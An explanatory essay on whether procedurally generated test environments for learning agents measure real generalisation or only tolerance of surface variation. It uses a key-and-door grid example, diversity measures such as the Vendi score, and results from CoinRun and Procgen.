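# Do procedurally generated test environments measure generalisation or only tolerance of surface variation?

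## What is a procedurally generated test, and what would it have to show?

A procedurally generated test is a test for learning agents in which a computer program makes the individual problems. Once written, the program can produce as many problems as needed by making random or parameterised choices, such as where the walls of a maze go, which objects lie in it, what they look like and what the goal is. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine learning research tasks this way, lists earlier uses in grid worlds, physics engines, three-dimensional worlds and video games. *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 55 environments suited to studying generalisation, 21 of which use this kind of random generation.

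Procedurally generated tests spread because researchers had for years trained game-playing agents on a fixed set of Atari video games and then scored them on those same games. Bamford, Jiang and colleagues write in *GriddlyJS* (2022) that agents trained this way fit the one environment so closely that they fail after even small changes to it. A program that generates endless variants lets the tester keep some back from training and see whether the agent copes with them. Whether coping with them shows that the agent has learned the intended skill depends on what the variants have in common.

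### A grid with a key, a door and a goal

A test might use a board of eight by eight squares. Walls fill the outer ring, and another wall runs from top to bottom inside it, leaving a left-hand room of eighteen squares and a right-hand room of twelve. There is a locked door somewhere in the inner wall. A robot and a key are in the left-hand room, and the goal is a green square in the bottom right corner of the right-hand room. Farama's *Door Key*, a task in the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, works in much the same way.

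The robot is the agent, and the board with its rules is the environment. At every step the agent gets an observation, which in Farama's version consists of a view of seven by seven squares, the direction the robot faces and a line of text stating the mission. It responds with an action, which can be turning left or right, stepping forward, picking something up, or toggling whatever is in front of it, such as the door. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. One attempt at a board is an episode, which ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time.

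Reward is the numerical feedback from the environment, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Farama's version gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. With 100 steps allowed, a robot that arrives after 20 gets 0.82. Picking up the key and opening the door earn no reward, either here or in the key-and-door grid in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). So the return shows whether the robot arrived and how fast, but not why it fetched the key. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by running it through many episodes and adjusting it to increase the return.

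The generator is the program that lays out the boards. Say it picks the height of the door (6 options), the robot's square (18), the key's square (17 remain) and the direction the robot faces (4). That gives 6 × 18 × 17 × 4 = 7,344 boards. Painting the walls in any of six colours raises the total to 44,064. The goal stays in the same corner on all of them. Each board is called an instance, or a level in games. A single number, the seed, determines all the random choices, so anyone who enters seed 12 gets the same board. The tester can train the agent on the boards from, for example, 200 seeds and keep other boards as held-out instances, which the agent sees only in the test.

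### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, written c, which identifies the instance. Kirk and colleagues build their survey on a version in which the context can change between episodes but not during one. The context determines where an episode starts, how the environment responds, what earns reward and what the agent observes, but the set of available actions is the same in every context.

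In the grid, c could be a list such as "door in row 3, key in column 2, row 5, robot facing north", or just the seed. The choice affects what a tester can do. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) contrasts MiniGrid, where a researcher can specify a board by listing the positions and appearance of its objects, with Procgen, a suite of generated arcade games that accepts only a seed.

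Write C for the set of all contexts. The tester chooses a training set C_train and a test set C_test from it. For a policy π, let R(π, C_train) be its average return over the training instances and R(π, C_test) its average return over the test instances. The generalisation gap is the difference:

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Generalisation here means that a policy learned on some instances also works on others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes this from generalising across states within one environment, as when a robot acts well on a square of its usual board that it has never visited.

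Suppose an agent has memorised a sequence of moves for each training board. It scores 0.82 in training and close to 0 on held-out boards, and the gap of about 0.8 reveals the memorisation. But an agent that acts at random scores close to 0 on both, so its gap is also close to 0. Kirk and colleagues point this out and recommend test return as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They note that if one algorithm has a higher test return but also a much larger gap, a cautious user might still prefer the other, because its performance is less likely to drop in a new setting.

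The formula also can't detect when an agent relies on a feature shared by every instance, and this limitation matters more for generated tests. When one generator supplies both the training and test sets, any such feature appears in both. An agent that has learned to head for the bottom right corner, because the goal is always there, will have a gap of zero and an excellent return on held-out boards.

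### Surface and structural variation

A difference between two instances is surface variation if the same solution procedure still works, and structural variation if it changes which procedure works. Repainting the walls of the grid is surface variation. Adding a second key that does not fit the lock is structural for a robot whose procedure is to grab the nearest key.

Psychologists have made the same distinction in studying people. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) sorted the features of a problem by whether they play a causal part in reaching the goal. In their example, a doctor must destroy a tumour with X-rays, but a beam strong enough to do so would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. A story about a general who sends small units down several roads to a fortress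 has the same solution, and the many differences between armies and X-rays are surface differences because they do not affect it. If the doctor had only one X-ray source, the plan would fail, so that difference would be structural.

Holyoak and Koh also describe earlier experiments in which people read the general's story before trying the X-ray problem. About 75% found the converging-beam solution after a hint to use the story, but only about 30% found it without the hint. Many people therefore knew a procedure that worked but did not see that it applied. Tolerating surface variation is an achievement, though often a smaller one than testers want to claim.

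The distinction doesn't specify whose procedure counts. A robot that replays a fixed list of moves fails if the key shifts by one square, so for this robot almost every difference between boards is structural. Another robot might know the rules of the grid and search through possible sequences of actions until it finds one that ends on the goal. The same search works if the goal moves, a second key appears or a door is open, so those differences are superficial for this robot, as every difference would be for an agent with a fully general procedure.

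The labels in current papers do not settle which variants test generalisation. *PlayTrain* (2026), a system that has a language model write small games, divides its variants into parametric, structural and visual ones. The structural variants include both new layouts that call for novel strategies and larger maps that make exploration harder, though a larger map may need only more of the same exploring. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) examines generalisation on MiniGrid boards with moving obstacles. Its variants differ in map size and in whether the agent and the obstacles start in fixed or random positions. Those differences would be structural for a policy tied to one board size, but not for one that walks towards the goal and steps around whatever is in the way.

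One could define structure without mentioning an agent. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each environment a signature made up of its tools, the form of its states, its transition rules and the interface of the program that checks success. A new seed counts as a new environment only if it changes the signature. This rule is clear and helps prevent inflated counts, but it doesn't measure whether an agent needs a different solution. Changing how a testing tool formats its results alters the signature, though the bug to be fixed may be the same. In the grid, moving the goal to the left-hand room would leave the signature unchanged, but any robot that always heads for the corner would fail.

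Ease of implementation also affects what generators vary. In their survey of 55 environments, Kirk and colleagues found that 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary what the agent observes, while 19 vary the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. They attribute this to engineering, since rearranging objects or changing how a scene looks takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

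### The policy that lacks the skill

If variation is superficial only relative to a procedure, the tester has to say which procedures the test is meant to rule out. A test then measures generalisation of a skill to the extent that no policy lacking the skill scores well on it. Let N be the set of policies that lack the skill, and consider the highest R(π, C_test) of any policy π in N. The further this value lies below the score of a policy that has the skill, the more a high score supports the claim that the agent has it.

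Read strictly, no finite test could meet the criterion, because a table listing the right moves for all 44,064 boards would score perfectly without any real skill. So N should contain only policies that an agent could plausibly acquire from the training instances. A table built in training has no entries for the held-out boards, so holding boards back rules out memorisation as the explanation for a high score. It may not rule out much else. Kirk and colleagues say that the common practice of training on the full range of seeds, apart from a few held out for testing, checks for little beyond memorising.

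Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the same limit with a toy example. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this pattern but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answers on new pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures could not show which rule the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart very similar colours. The rats were actually smelling the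 paint, and they lost this apparent ability when the experimenters controlled for smell.

Suppose two robots are tested on the key-and-door grid. The planner uses a model of what keys and doors do to infer that the wall blocks its way to the goal, and it fetches the key to get past the wall. The routine-follower goes to the key, goes to the door, opens it and walks to the bottom right corner, and would do so whether or not the goal was there. Both robots reach the goal on every held-out board, average 0.82 and have a gap of zero.

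If the tester wants to know whether an agent can work out what it needs to reach a goal, this test fails the criterion badly, because the routine-follower lacks that skill and gets full marks. If the goal could appear anywhere in the right-hand room, the routine-follower would fail on most boards, but a slightly better routine that heads for the green square wherever it is would pass. Suppose the tester then puts the goal in the left-hand room, six steps from the robot. The planner walks straight there and scores about 0.95. The improved routine first fetches the key and opens the door, arrives after perhaps 26 steps, and scores about 0.77. A test that counted only successes would still rate the two as equal. Adding a second key that does not fit the lock lowers a routine's results more, because a routine that takes the nearest key fails on about half the boards.

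With enough of these patches, the routine has the skill. How many it needs depends on what the tester set out to measure. Someone who only wanted a robot that can find a key, open a door and walk to a fixed spot from any starting position could keep the original generator, because for that purpose the routine-follower already has the skill. Geirhos and colleagues concede this when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

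Psychologists call the general problem construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for checking it through a network of expected relations, in which scores on one test should correlate with scores on others as theory predicts. The criterion above is less demanding, and it is easy to apply to generated environments because a programmer can write the routine-follower in a few lines and run it on every board. If the routine-follower scores well, a high score on the test is weak evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Even if it scores badly, the test passes only provisionally, because a cleverer routine may still succeed. A system's low score can also be misleading, since a planner that could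 not recognise a key in an unfamiliar colour would fail for reasons unrelated to planning.

People who build and criticise these tests disagree mainly about which unskilled policies a test should guard against. Some treat held-out instances as enough. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains language models to search for answers in fictional worlds and tests them in other generated worlds that share no facts with the training data. The agents score as well there as in training, and the paper concludes that they have learned a general search skill. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, gives the best reason for holding levels back, because agents trained there on a fixed sequence of levels looked competent but had learned almost nothing about other levels. Kirk and colleagues think seeds give researchers too little control and want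 them to control individual factors of variation, so that a test can target one kind of generalisation at a time. Others look to new rules or human designers. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates work that adds scenarios within one way of interacting from work that adds new transitions, observations and rewards, and it links the second kind to broader generalisation across environments. Bamford and colleagues found that levels designed by people were a promising source of harder problems than their generator supplied. A harder level is not necessarily a better test, though, because it may also be hard for an agent that has the skill.

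## How many different problems does a generator produce?

The key-and-door generator could produce 44,064 boards, and a single routine solved all of them. A large number of instances is therefore weak evidence that a test contains many different problems. Several measures are meant to count the differences that matter, but their results for the same set of boards can differ by a factor of thousands.

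### One grid, 46,080 boards

Suppose the programmer makes the generator more generous. It now picks one of 12 wall textures, one of 8 floor textures and one of 8 colours for the key. It also picks one of 20 layouts, which fix where the robot, key and door go, and one of 3 goal plans:

- Under the direct plan, the green square is in the left-hand room and the robot can walk straight to it.
- Under the key plan, the green square is in the right-hand room, so the robot has to fetch the key and open the door.
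- Under the ball plan, a ball also blocks the door, and the robot has to carry it out of the way before using the key.

The choices are independent, so the number of boards is their product:

12 × 8 × 8 × 20 × 3 = 46,080

This test has 46,080 instances, but a robot that can already recognise keys and find its way around a room has only three plans to learn.

Surface variation is also the easiest way to raise the total. Giving the ceiling ten possible pictures would raise it to 460,800 without changing the three plans. A fourth plan would raise it only to 61,440, and the programmer would have to write new objects or rules and then check that every board still has a solution.

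By the same arithmetic, held-out boards can be new to the agent yet involve no new plan. If an agent trains on 500 boards chosen at random, about 99% of the 46,080 remain unseen. But each plan accounts for a third of the boards, so the training set is practically certain to include all three plans. Even ten random boards would include all three about 95% of the time.

A large test set doesn't show how an agent would do on a new kind of plan. An agent that has learned the direct and key plans but not the ball plan would score about 67% on 1,000 held-out boards, with a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. That margin reflects only how well the 1,000 boards represent the rest of this generator's output. Testing on 10,000 boards would make the score more precise, but it still wouldn't test the agent on a fourth plan.

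Even the count of three problems depends on the agent. A robot that replays fixed lists of moves faces 60 problems, one for each pairing of layout and plan, while a planner that searches for a route to the green square faces one.

### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Game designers ran into this problem before people who test learning agents did. Kate Compton, a designer and researcher of generative software, gave the best-known description of it in her 2016 essay *So you want to build a generator*. A program can easily produce 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal, she wrote, with the oats lying differently in each. Every bowl is mathematically unique, but a person just sees a lot of oatmeal.

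Compton was concerned with what players notice, but someone testing an agent cares about what the agent has to do. A board with pink brick walls may need the same plan as one with green tiles, even though they look very different. Two boards that look almost identical may need different plans because one has a ball in front of the door.

Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead proposed a way to inspect a generator's output in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010). They scored each level on properties that affect play, rather than counting levels. For a generator of platform games, they used linearity, which is roughly how closely a level follows a straight line, and leniency, which is how forgiving it is of a player's mistakes. Plotting the levels on these two axes shows where they cluster and which kinds the generator rarely or never makes.

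For the grid, the axes could be the length of the shortest solution and the number of objects the robot must handle. Each pairing of layout and plan comes in 768 combinations of textures and key colour, which would all fall on the same point, so the chart would have at most 60 points. They would lie in three bands, because the robot handles no objects under the direct plan, two under the key plan (the key and the door) and three under the ball plan. If the designer chose brightness and number of colours as the axes instead, the points would spread widely and the chart would not show the differences between plans.

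### Similarity and the Vendi score

Charts are hard to compare across generators, so researchers often want a single number. The Vendi score (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses it to check the variety of environments written by a language model.

The calculation starts with a rule that gives every pair of items a similarity, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. With n items, these values fill a table K with n rows and n columns. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, written λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches space along its main directions. Here each one can stand for the share of the set that lies along one independent kind of difference. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

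VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Entropy is low when a few shares dominate and high when there are many equal shares. If all n items are identical, there is a single share of 1 and the score is 1. If no two items have anything in common, there are n equal shares and the score is n.

Suppose two boards get a similarity of 1 when they need the same plan and 0 otherwise. The table for all 46,080 boards then has three blocks of ones, each covering 15,360 boards, and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the table by 46,080 gives three eigenvalues of 1/3, and the rest are zero. Their entropy is log 3, so the score is exactly 3.

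Other rules give other scores for the same boards:

| How similar two boards are | Vendi score of the 46,080 boards |
|---|---|
| 1 if they need the same plan, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| The fraction they share of the five features (wall, floor, key colour, layout, plan) | about 35 |
| 1 if they have the same layout and plan, otherwise 0 | 60 |
| 1 if they have the same wall, floor and key colour, otherwise 0 | 768 |
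| 1 only if they are the same board | 46,080 |

The rule based on shared features gives a floor texture the same weight as a plan, although it may look the most neutral of the rules. Its score of 35 doesn't match any set of problems someone could list.

The Vendi score also depends on how common each kind of item is. If 90% of the boards used the key plan and 5% used each of the others, the score by plan would fall from 3 to about 1.5. This makes the score useful for describing what an agent usually meets, but less useful for judging a test, because a rare plan may be the one that exposes an agent with a fixed routine.

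Liu and colleagues compute similarity from the text of each environment, since labelling plans by hand would be impractical for thousands of environments. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On the grid, this method would probably miss differences between plans, because the descriptions of any two boards would differ by only a few words. If every pair among 100 boards had a similarity of 0.95, the score would be about 1.5, whether the boards needed one plan or three.

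### Differences in behaviour

A measure of the difference between environments could compare what happens when an agent acts in them and ignore how they are specified. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define a behavioural distance of this kind in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They argue that agents need to train under changing rules, and they want to be able to tell whether a newly generated rule set is different for the agent.

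Take two environments, E and E′. At every step t, a record z_t notes what the agent observed, what it did and what feedback it got. Let H be the number of steps to watch and Π a set of policies used as probes. P(z_1:H | π, E) is the probability of each possible sequence of H records when policy π acts in E. The behavioural distance is the largest difference that any of the probes can produce:

d(E, E′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z_1:H | π, E), P(z_1:H | π, E′) )

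D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and sup means the largest value, or the limit if no single probe reaches it. A distance of zero means none of the probes can tell the two environments apart within H steps.

Behavioural distance ignores differences that exist only in the code. One environment that Liu and colleagues print in full concerns a dispute over a car whose owner fears losing it when their grandfather dies. The program randomly decides whether there is a will, what it contains, whether the loan has a clause about death, whether an aunt is making threats and whether the grandfather is likely to sign the car over, which gives 32 versions. But Liu and colleagues note that about half of the program's variables are narrative details that it sets and never uses. Two versions that differ only in such a variable would have a behavioural distance of zero.

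On the grid, however, the distance counts too many boards as different. If two boards have different wall textures and the robot can see them, its first observation already differs. Suppose D is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same record. Changing the texture then gives the maximum distance of 1, as does adding a ball in front of the door, so D can't show that the ball matters more. As long as the probes look around long enough to see each board, all 46,080 count as different.

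The distance can also fail to distinguish boards that pose different problems. Suppose two boards look the same, but the key fits the lock on only one of them, so the other has no solution. The distance between them is still zero if no probe in Π tries the key, or if H is too short for the robot to reach the door.

Zhang and colleagues designed the distance to compare rule sets, not to count boards. They treat a new goal or starting position as a new task within the same environment, so the layouts and plans are all tasks and the grid is one environment. Wall textures are harder to classify. A texture belongs to the task if the programmer stores it as part of the starting state, but to the environment if the program applies it when turning the state into a picture, even though the robot sees the same thing either way.

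### Differences in structure

The signature that He and colleagues give each environment instead depends on its specification and excludes its content, such as problem texts and starting states. It is a hash, a short code computed from a longer description so that equal descriptions get equal codes. The description covers the tools, the state schema (the fields in which the environment stores its state), the transition rules and the success check. The transition rules include the form of the replies, the errors that can occur and whether a tool remembers earlier calls.

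All the grid's boards have the same actions and rules, and the robot succeeds on each by reaching the green square. If the state schema has a field for balls on every board, including those without one, the generator produces only one signature. That signature correctly ignores differences in texture, but it also ignores the differences between the three plans.

He and colleagues applied the rule to four pools of environments for language-model agents. In the pool for mathematics and coding, where the agent uses a Python tool, 2,048 outputs of the generator had 256 distinct signatures. Of these, 94 differ in their set of tools, 88 have matching tools but a different state schema, and the remaining 74 differ only in their transitions. For example, one version of the Python tool clears its variables between calls, while another keeps them.

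The other pools shrank from 1,024 to 128 for software repair, from 768 to 96 for websites and from 1,792 to 224 for apps, which makes the ratio exactly eight to one in all four pools. Such a regular ratio looks more like a target that the experimenters set than a natural rate of duplication, so it doesn't show that seven out of eight generated environments are usually copies. More informatively, they estimate that the generator for mathematics and coding can produce at most 384 different signatures, however many seeds it gets.

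Even the reduced numbers may overstate how many different problems there are, because the 128 software environments come from only 11 code repositories, with about 12 structural variants of each. He and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the signature as a rule for removing duplicates, and they count repositories, apps and sites separately as "worlds". A tester could therefore describe the same pool as 1,024 outputs, 128 structures or 11 worlds. In He and colleagues' training experiments, extra seeds that left the signature unchanged added very little.

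They also ran a check that resembles a behavioural distance. They made short sequences of three tool calls and recorded how often environments with a tool of the same name returned different types of observation. This happened for 33% of the sequences in the mathematics and coding pool and 60% in the app pool. Comparing types avoids the problem with wall textures, since views of a blue wall and a grey wall are the same type of observation, but it also misses whether a view contains a ball.

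### What audits of generated sets found

Liu and colleagues carried out one of the more detailed checks. In their system, SPADE, one language model both writes environments as Python programs and learns to solve them. In most runs, the model bases each environment on a document from a collection of 15,000 documents, mainly about mathematics and science. Their main run produced 3,310 environments for games and puzzles.

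All 3,310 programs were different, but they had 2,388 different starting states and came from 1,513 documents. A language model sorted them into 13 subject areas, with mathematics making up 30% and physics 20%. In 97 of 100 logged training steps, every starting state was new. However, new starting states do not guarantee new problems. If the grid generator never repeated a board, it could supply 1,920 batches of 24, and the robot would still need only three plans.

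The Vendi scores are more informative because Liu and colleagues calibrated them. A batch of 24 identical environments scored 1, and batches from a single subject area scored between 14.8 and 16.5. Batches drawn from across the whole run scored 21.3, which they treat as the practical ceiling. Individual training steps scored about 21 throughout, so the model did not drift towards writing one kind of environment. But because the ceiling comes from the run's own output, reaching it shows only that each batch was about as varied as the whole run, not how varied the run was.

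Removing the documents had a drastic effect. Liu and colleagues divided the Vendi score by the number of environments, using samples of 100:

| Run | Vendi score per environment |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.68 |
| Without a memory of earlier environments | 0.69 |
| Without memory or training of the environment writer | 0.70 |
| Without documents | 0.04 |

A value of 0.04 means that 100 environments contained about four effectively different ones. At one stage, the run without documents produced the same maze with rotating obstacles 41 times in a row, changing only the layout and minor details of the rules. Liu and colleagues also found the collapse when they compared the texts by their vocabulary, so it does not depend on one way of measuring meaning.

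They report a value of 0.12 for a fixed pool of environments generated before training, but exclude it from the comparison because they produced the pool under a different protocol. It therefore shouldn't be used as evidence that fixed pools are repetitive. The ratio also depends heavily on sample size. Judged by plan, the same grid generator would score about 0.12 on a sample of 24 boards, 0.03 on a sample of 100 and less than 0.0001 on the full set.

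High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. A maze that appears 41 times is repetitive by almost any standard. But when the text model scores an environment about radar as different from one about heat engines, the score may reflect the difference in subject. Both could consist of the same steps of taking a measurement, adjusting a control and checking the result. Liu and colleagues found something similar in a separate set of environments for practising tool use, which simulate banks, shops and support desks. The basic structure stayed much the same throughout training, while the model filled it with new records, names and sequences of instructions.

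*AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) describes a second large collection and gives counts at several levels. The collection consists of simulated companies in which an agent uses business software. Jeong and Yoon generate each company before its tasks because, they argue, adding tasks does not necessarily add variety to the worlds behind them. They report 4,783 environments in total and a training set of 43,300 tasks made from 4,326 of them. Those tasks draw on 842 tools and 222 kinds of data table, but only 148 combinations of services, or about 290 tasks per combination on average. The paper gives two figures for the number of industries, 14 and 2,287, presumably because one set of labels is much finer than the other.

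The best count may not be 148 either. Two companies with the same services may have different rules, such as requiring a record in one service after an event in another. The software does not create that record automatically, so the agent has to know the rule and follow it. Grouping the tasks by such rules would come closer to counting plans. Jeong and Yoon describe all 43,300 as investigation tasks, and many of them may require the same steps with different tools.

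Their training run used 3,200 of the tasks, or 7.4%, and they say that this sample still covered the tools, tables and service combinations broadly. That is reassuring for training, but it also means that tasks held back at random from this collection would contain few tools or services that the agent had never encountered, just as ten boards usually show all three plans.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey, helps explain why such audits are uncommon. It finds that there are established ways to check whether a generated environment works correctly, but too little research on how to evaluate diversity.

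### Counting by what solves each board

To find out how many plans a generator requires, a tester could write a few routines and record which boards each one solves. On the grid, one routine might walk straight to the green square. A second would fetch the key and open the door first, and a third would also move any ball in the way. All three would solve the boards that need only a direct walk, the second and third would solve those that need the key, and only the third would solve those where a ball must be moved. Grouping the boards by which routines solve them gives three groups of 15,360 boards, regardless of texture or layout.

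This is a version of the behavioural distance that uses the routines as probes and records only success or failure. If boards in the same group have a similarity of 1 and boards in different groups have a similarity of 0, the Vendi score is again 3.

The exercise also shows, as none of the counts would, that the routine that moves the ball succeeds on all 46,080 boards. One fixed routine can therefore get full marks for success even though the generator has three plans.

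The result still depends on which routines the tester writes. Adding a robot that recognises only yellow keys would make key colour count as a difference, and adding one that gets lost in long corridors would make some differences in layout count too. Each of these measures requires a similar decision. Users of the Vendi score choose what makes two items similar, Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of probes open, and He and colleagues decided in advance that tools matter and content does not. A claim that a test contains thousands of different problems can be checked only if the test's makers say what they counted as different.

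## What have held-out levels shown about game-playing agents?

Held-out levels can catch agents that have memorised their training levels even if there is little variety in what must be solved, as long as the generator makes enough levels that a memorised list of moves is useless. For example, a generator whose levels require only three different plans can reveal that an agent has learned none of them.

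Researchers had good reason to suspect that agents with high scores had memorised their training levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained an agent on one hand-designed level of a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to take a key to a door while avoiding or killing enemies. The agent averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8 on that level. On four other hand-designed levels of the same game, it averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, no better than random play.

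### CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to measure this kind of overfitting. The player starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. Levels differ in difficulty, section size and obstacle position.

They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, giving each 256 million steps. They then tested all nine on new levels from the same generator and repeated the whole experiment five times. With the larger of their two standard neural networks, the agents solved these shares of the levels:

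| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels had the highest training score of the group, but it failed on a third of the new levels. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a second environment, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it and has to find its way through mazes of up to 25 squares a side. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

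### Procgen

CoinRun was a single game, so a group at OpenAI, including some of the same researchers, followed it with Procgen, a suite of 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes how each generator works. In Maze, Heist and Chaser, a standard maze algorithm lays out the corridors. CaveFlyer and Jumper generate caves with cellular automata, simple rules that turn each cell into rock or open space depending on its neighbours. Climber and Ninja build levels by adding one reachable platform after another. In BigFish, the program sets only when and where the other fish appear, and in BossFight it sets the boss's health, the number of rounds and the order of attacks. The programs also select backgrounds and artwork in every game.

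All 16 Procgen games show the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and offer the same 15 actions. The developers estimate that more than 99% of levels have a solution. They wanted performance to depend mainly on recognising important objects and reacting to them with the right movements, and they designed the standard versions to need little memory. Procgen therefore tests seeing and reacting more than planning.

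The developers trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million steps per game. For each game, they compared training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested the agents on levels from the generator's full range. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

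In many of the games, the training score also rose once the training set grew past a certain size. That is unusual, because a larger set is normally harder to fit. The developers suggest that a varied set contains easy levels, where an agent can learn skills it needs for hard ones. To support this, they trained the same algorithm on just one hard level, chosen by hand, in each of eight games. It earned no reward in 200 million steps.

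Training agents on every size of level set takes a lot of computation, so "Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" recommends a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 levels and 25 million steps for an easier version of the games. The paper uses 500 because agents begin to generalise at around that number. A high score therefore shows that a method learns a game's general pattern from few levels, but not that the pattern is broad, since a less efficient method may reach the same score with 10,000 levels.

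The developers' strongest argument for generated levels comes from an experiment in which they fixed the order of the levels. Normally, each episode uses a level drawn at random from the training set. Here, every episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced through the same sequence until it failed, which ended the episode. Atari games present levels in roughly this way. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the developers then tested them on levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

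Both phases used the same generator, so an unfamiliar kind of level can't explain the failure. The experiment is good evidence that memorisation can raise scores on a fixed sequence.

The developers also checked for one kind of unskilled success. They trained agents that could not see the screen, to find out what score was trivially achievable. On the easier setting these agents got about 5 points out of 10 in both CoinRun and Maze, and 3.5 out of 10 in Heist. Procgen's normalised score treats this as zero:

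normalised score = (R − R_min) ÷ (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's average return, R_min is roughly a blind agent's average return, and R_max is roughly the best possible return. So an agent that solves 60% of CoinRun levels has a normalised score of only 0.2.

### The competition with four hidden games

In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) describe a competition based on Procgen at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference. The competition had 545 registered participants, and ten teams reached the final. The organisers added four games that the teams never saw: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone.

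The teams submitted code for training agents rather than finished agents. For each of the 20 games, the organisers used the code to train an agent from scratch on 200 levels for 8 million steps, then tested it on 1,000 randomly sampled levels. Every agent had therefore practised the game on which it was tested, so the results don't show whether agents can play unfamiliar games. The hidden games guarded against teams tuning their methods to the 16 public ones, but only to a limited extent, because the final score was an average over all 20 games.

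The winning team, TRI, had a normalised score of 0.608, against 0.529 for the runner-up and 0.200 for the organisers' PPO baseline. The runner-up also used PPO and attributed its improvement to careful tuning and a penalty on large network weights. Much of the gap in score between the baseline and the leaders therefore did not require a new kind of algorithm.

A second track used the same number of steps but put no limit on training levels. TRI won that too, with 0.768, but the other rankings changed a good deal. The team that came second with unlimited levels, scoring 0.734, came eighth with 200 levels, scoring 0.445. The runner-up in the 200-level track came seventh with unlimited levels. Restricting the levels therefore measured something besides how fast a method learns, which supports using held-out levels to compare methods.

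### Measuring memorisation inside the network

A gap between training and test scores suggests memorisation but doesn't show what the agent has stored. Researchers have therefore examined the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the screen before choosing an action. If researchers can tell from those numbers which training level the agent is in, the agent could be recognising levels and recalling what to do in each.

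*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* illustrates the danger with a small grid on which pale green tiles lead to the goal. One training level has a shortcut. A new level looks identical to it from the starting square, where the agent sees only the adjacent tiles. An agent that recognises levels mistakes the new level for the training level and tries to take the shortcut, which isn't there, while an agent that has learned to follow the green tiles reaches the goal.

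The standard measure is the mutual information I(Z; L) between the representation Z and the identity L of the training level, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the representation contains no information about the level. With 200 equally common levels, it reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of 200 or about 5.3, if the representation always identifies the level.

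To estimate mutual information on Procgen, the researchers trained a simple classifier to name the level from the representation of a single screen. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the 200 levels. Across games and training methods, higher mutual information went with a larger gap, with a rank correlation of 0.53. If two of their results are picked at random, the one with more mutual information has the larger gap about three times out of four.

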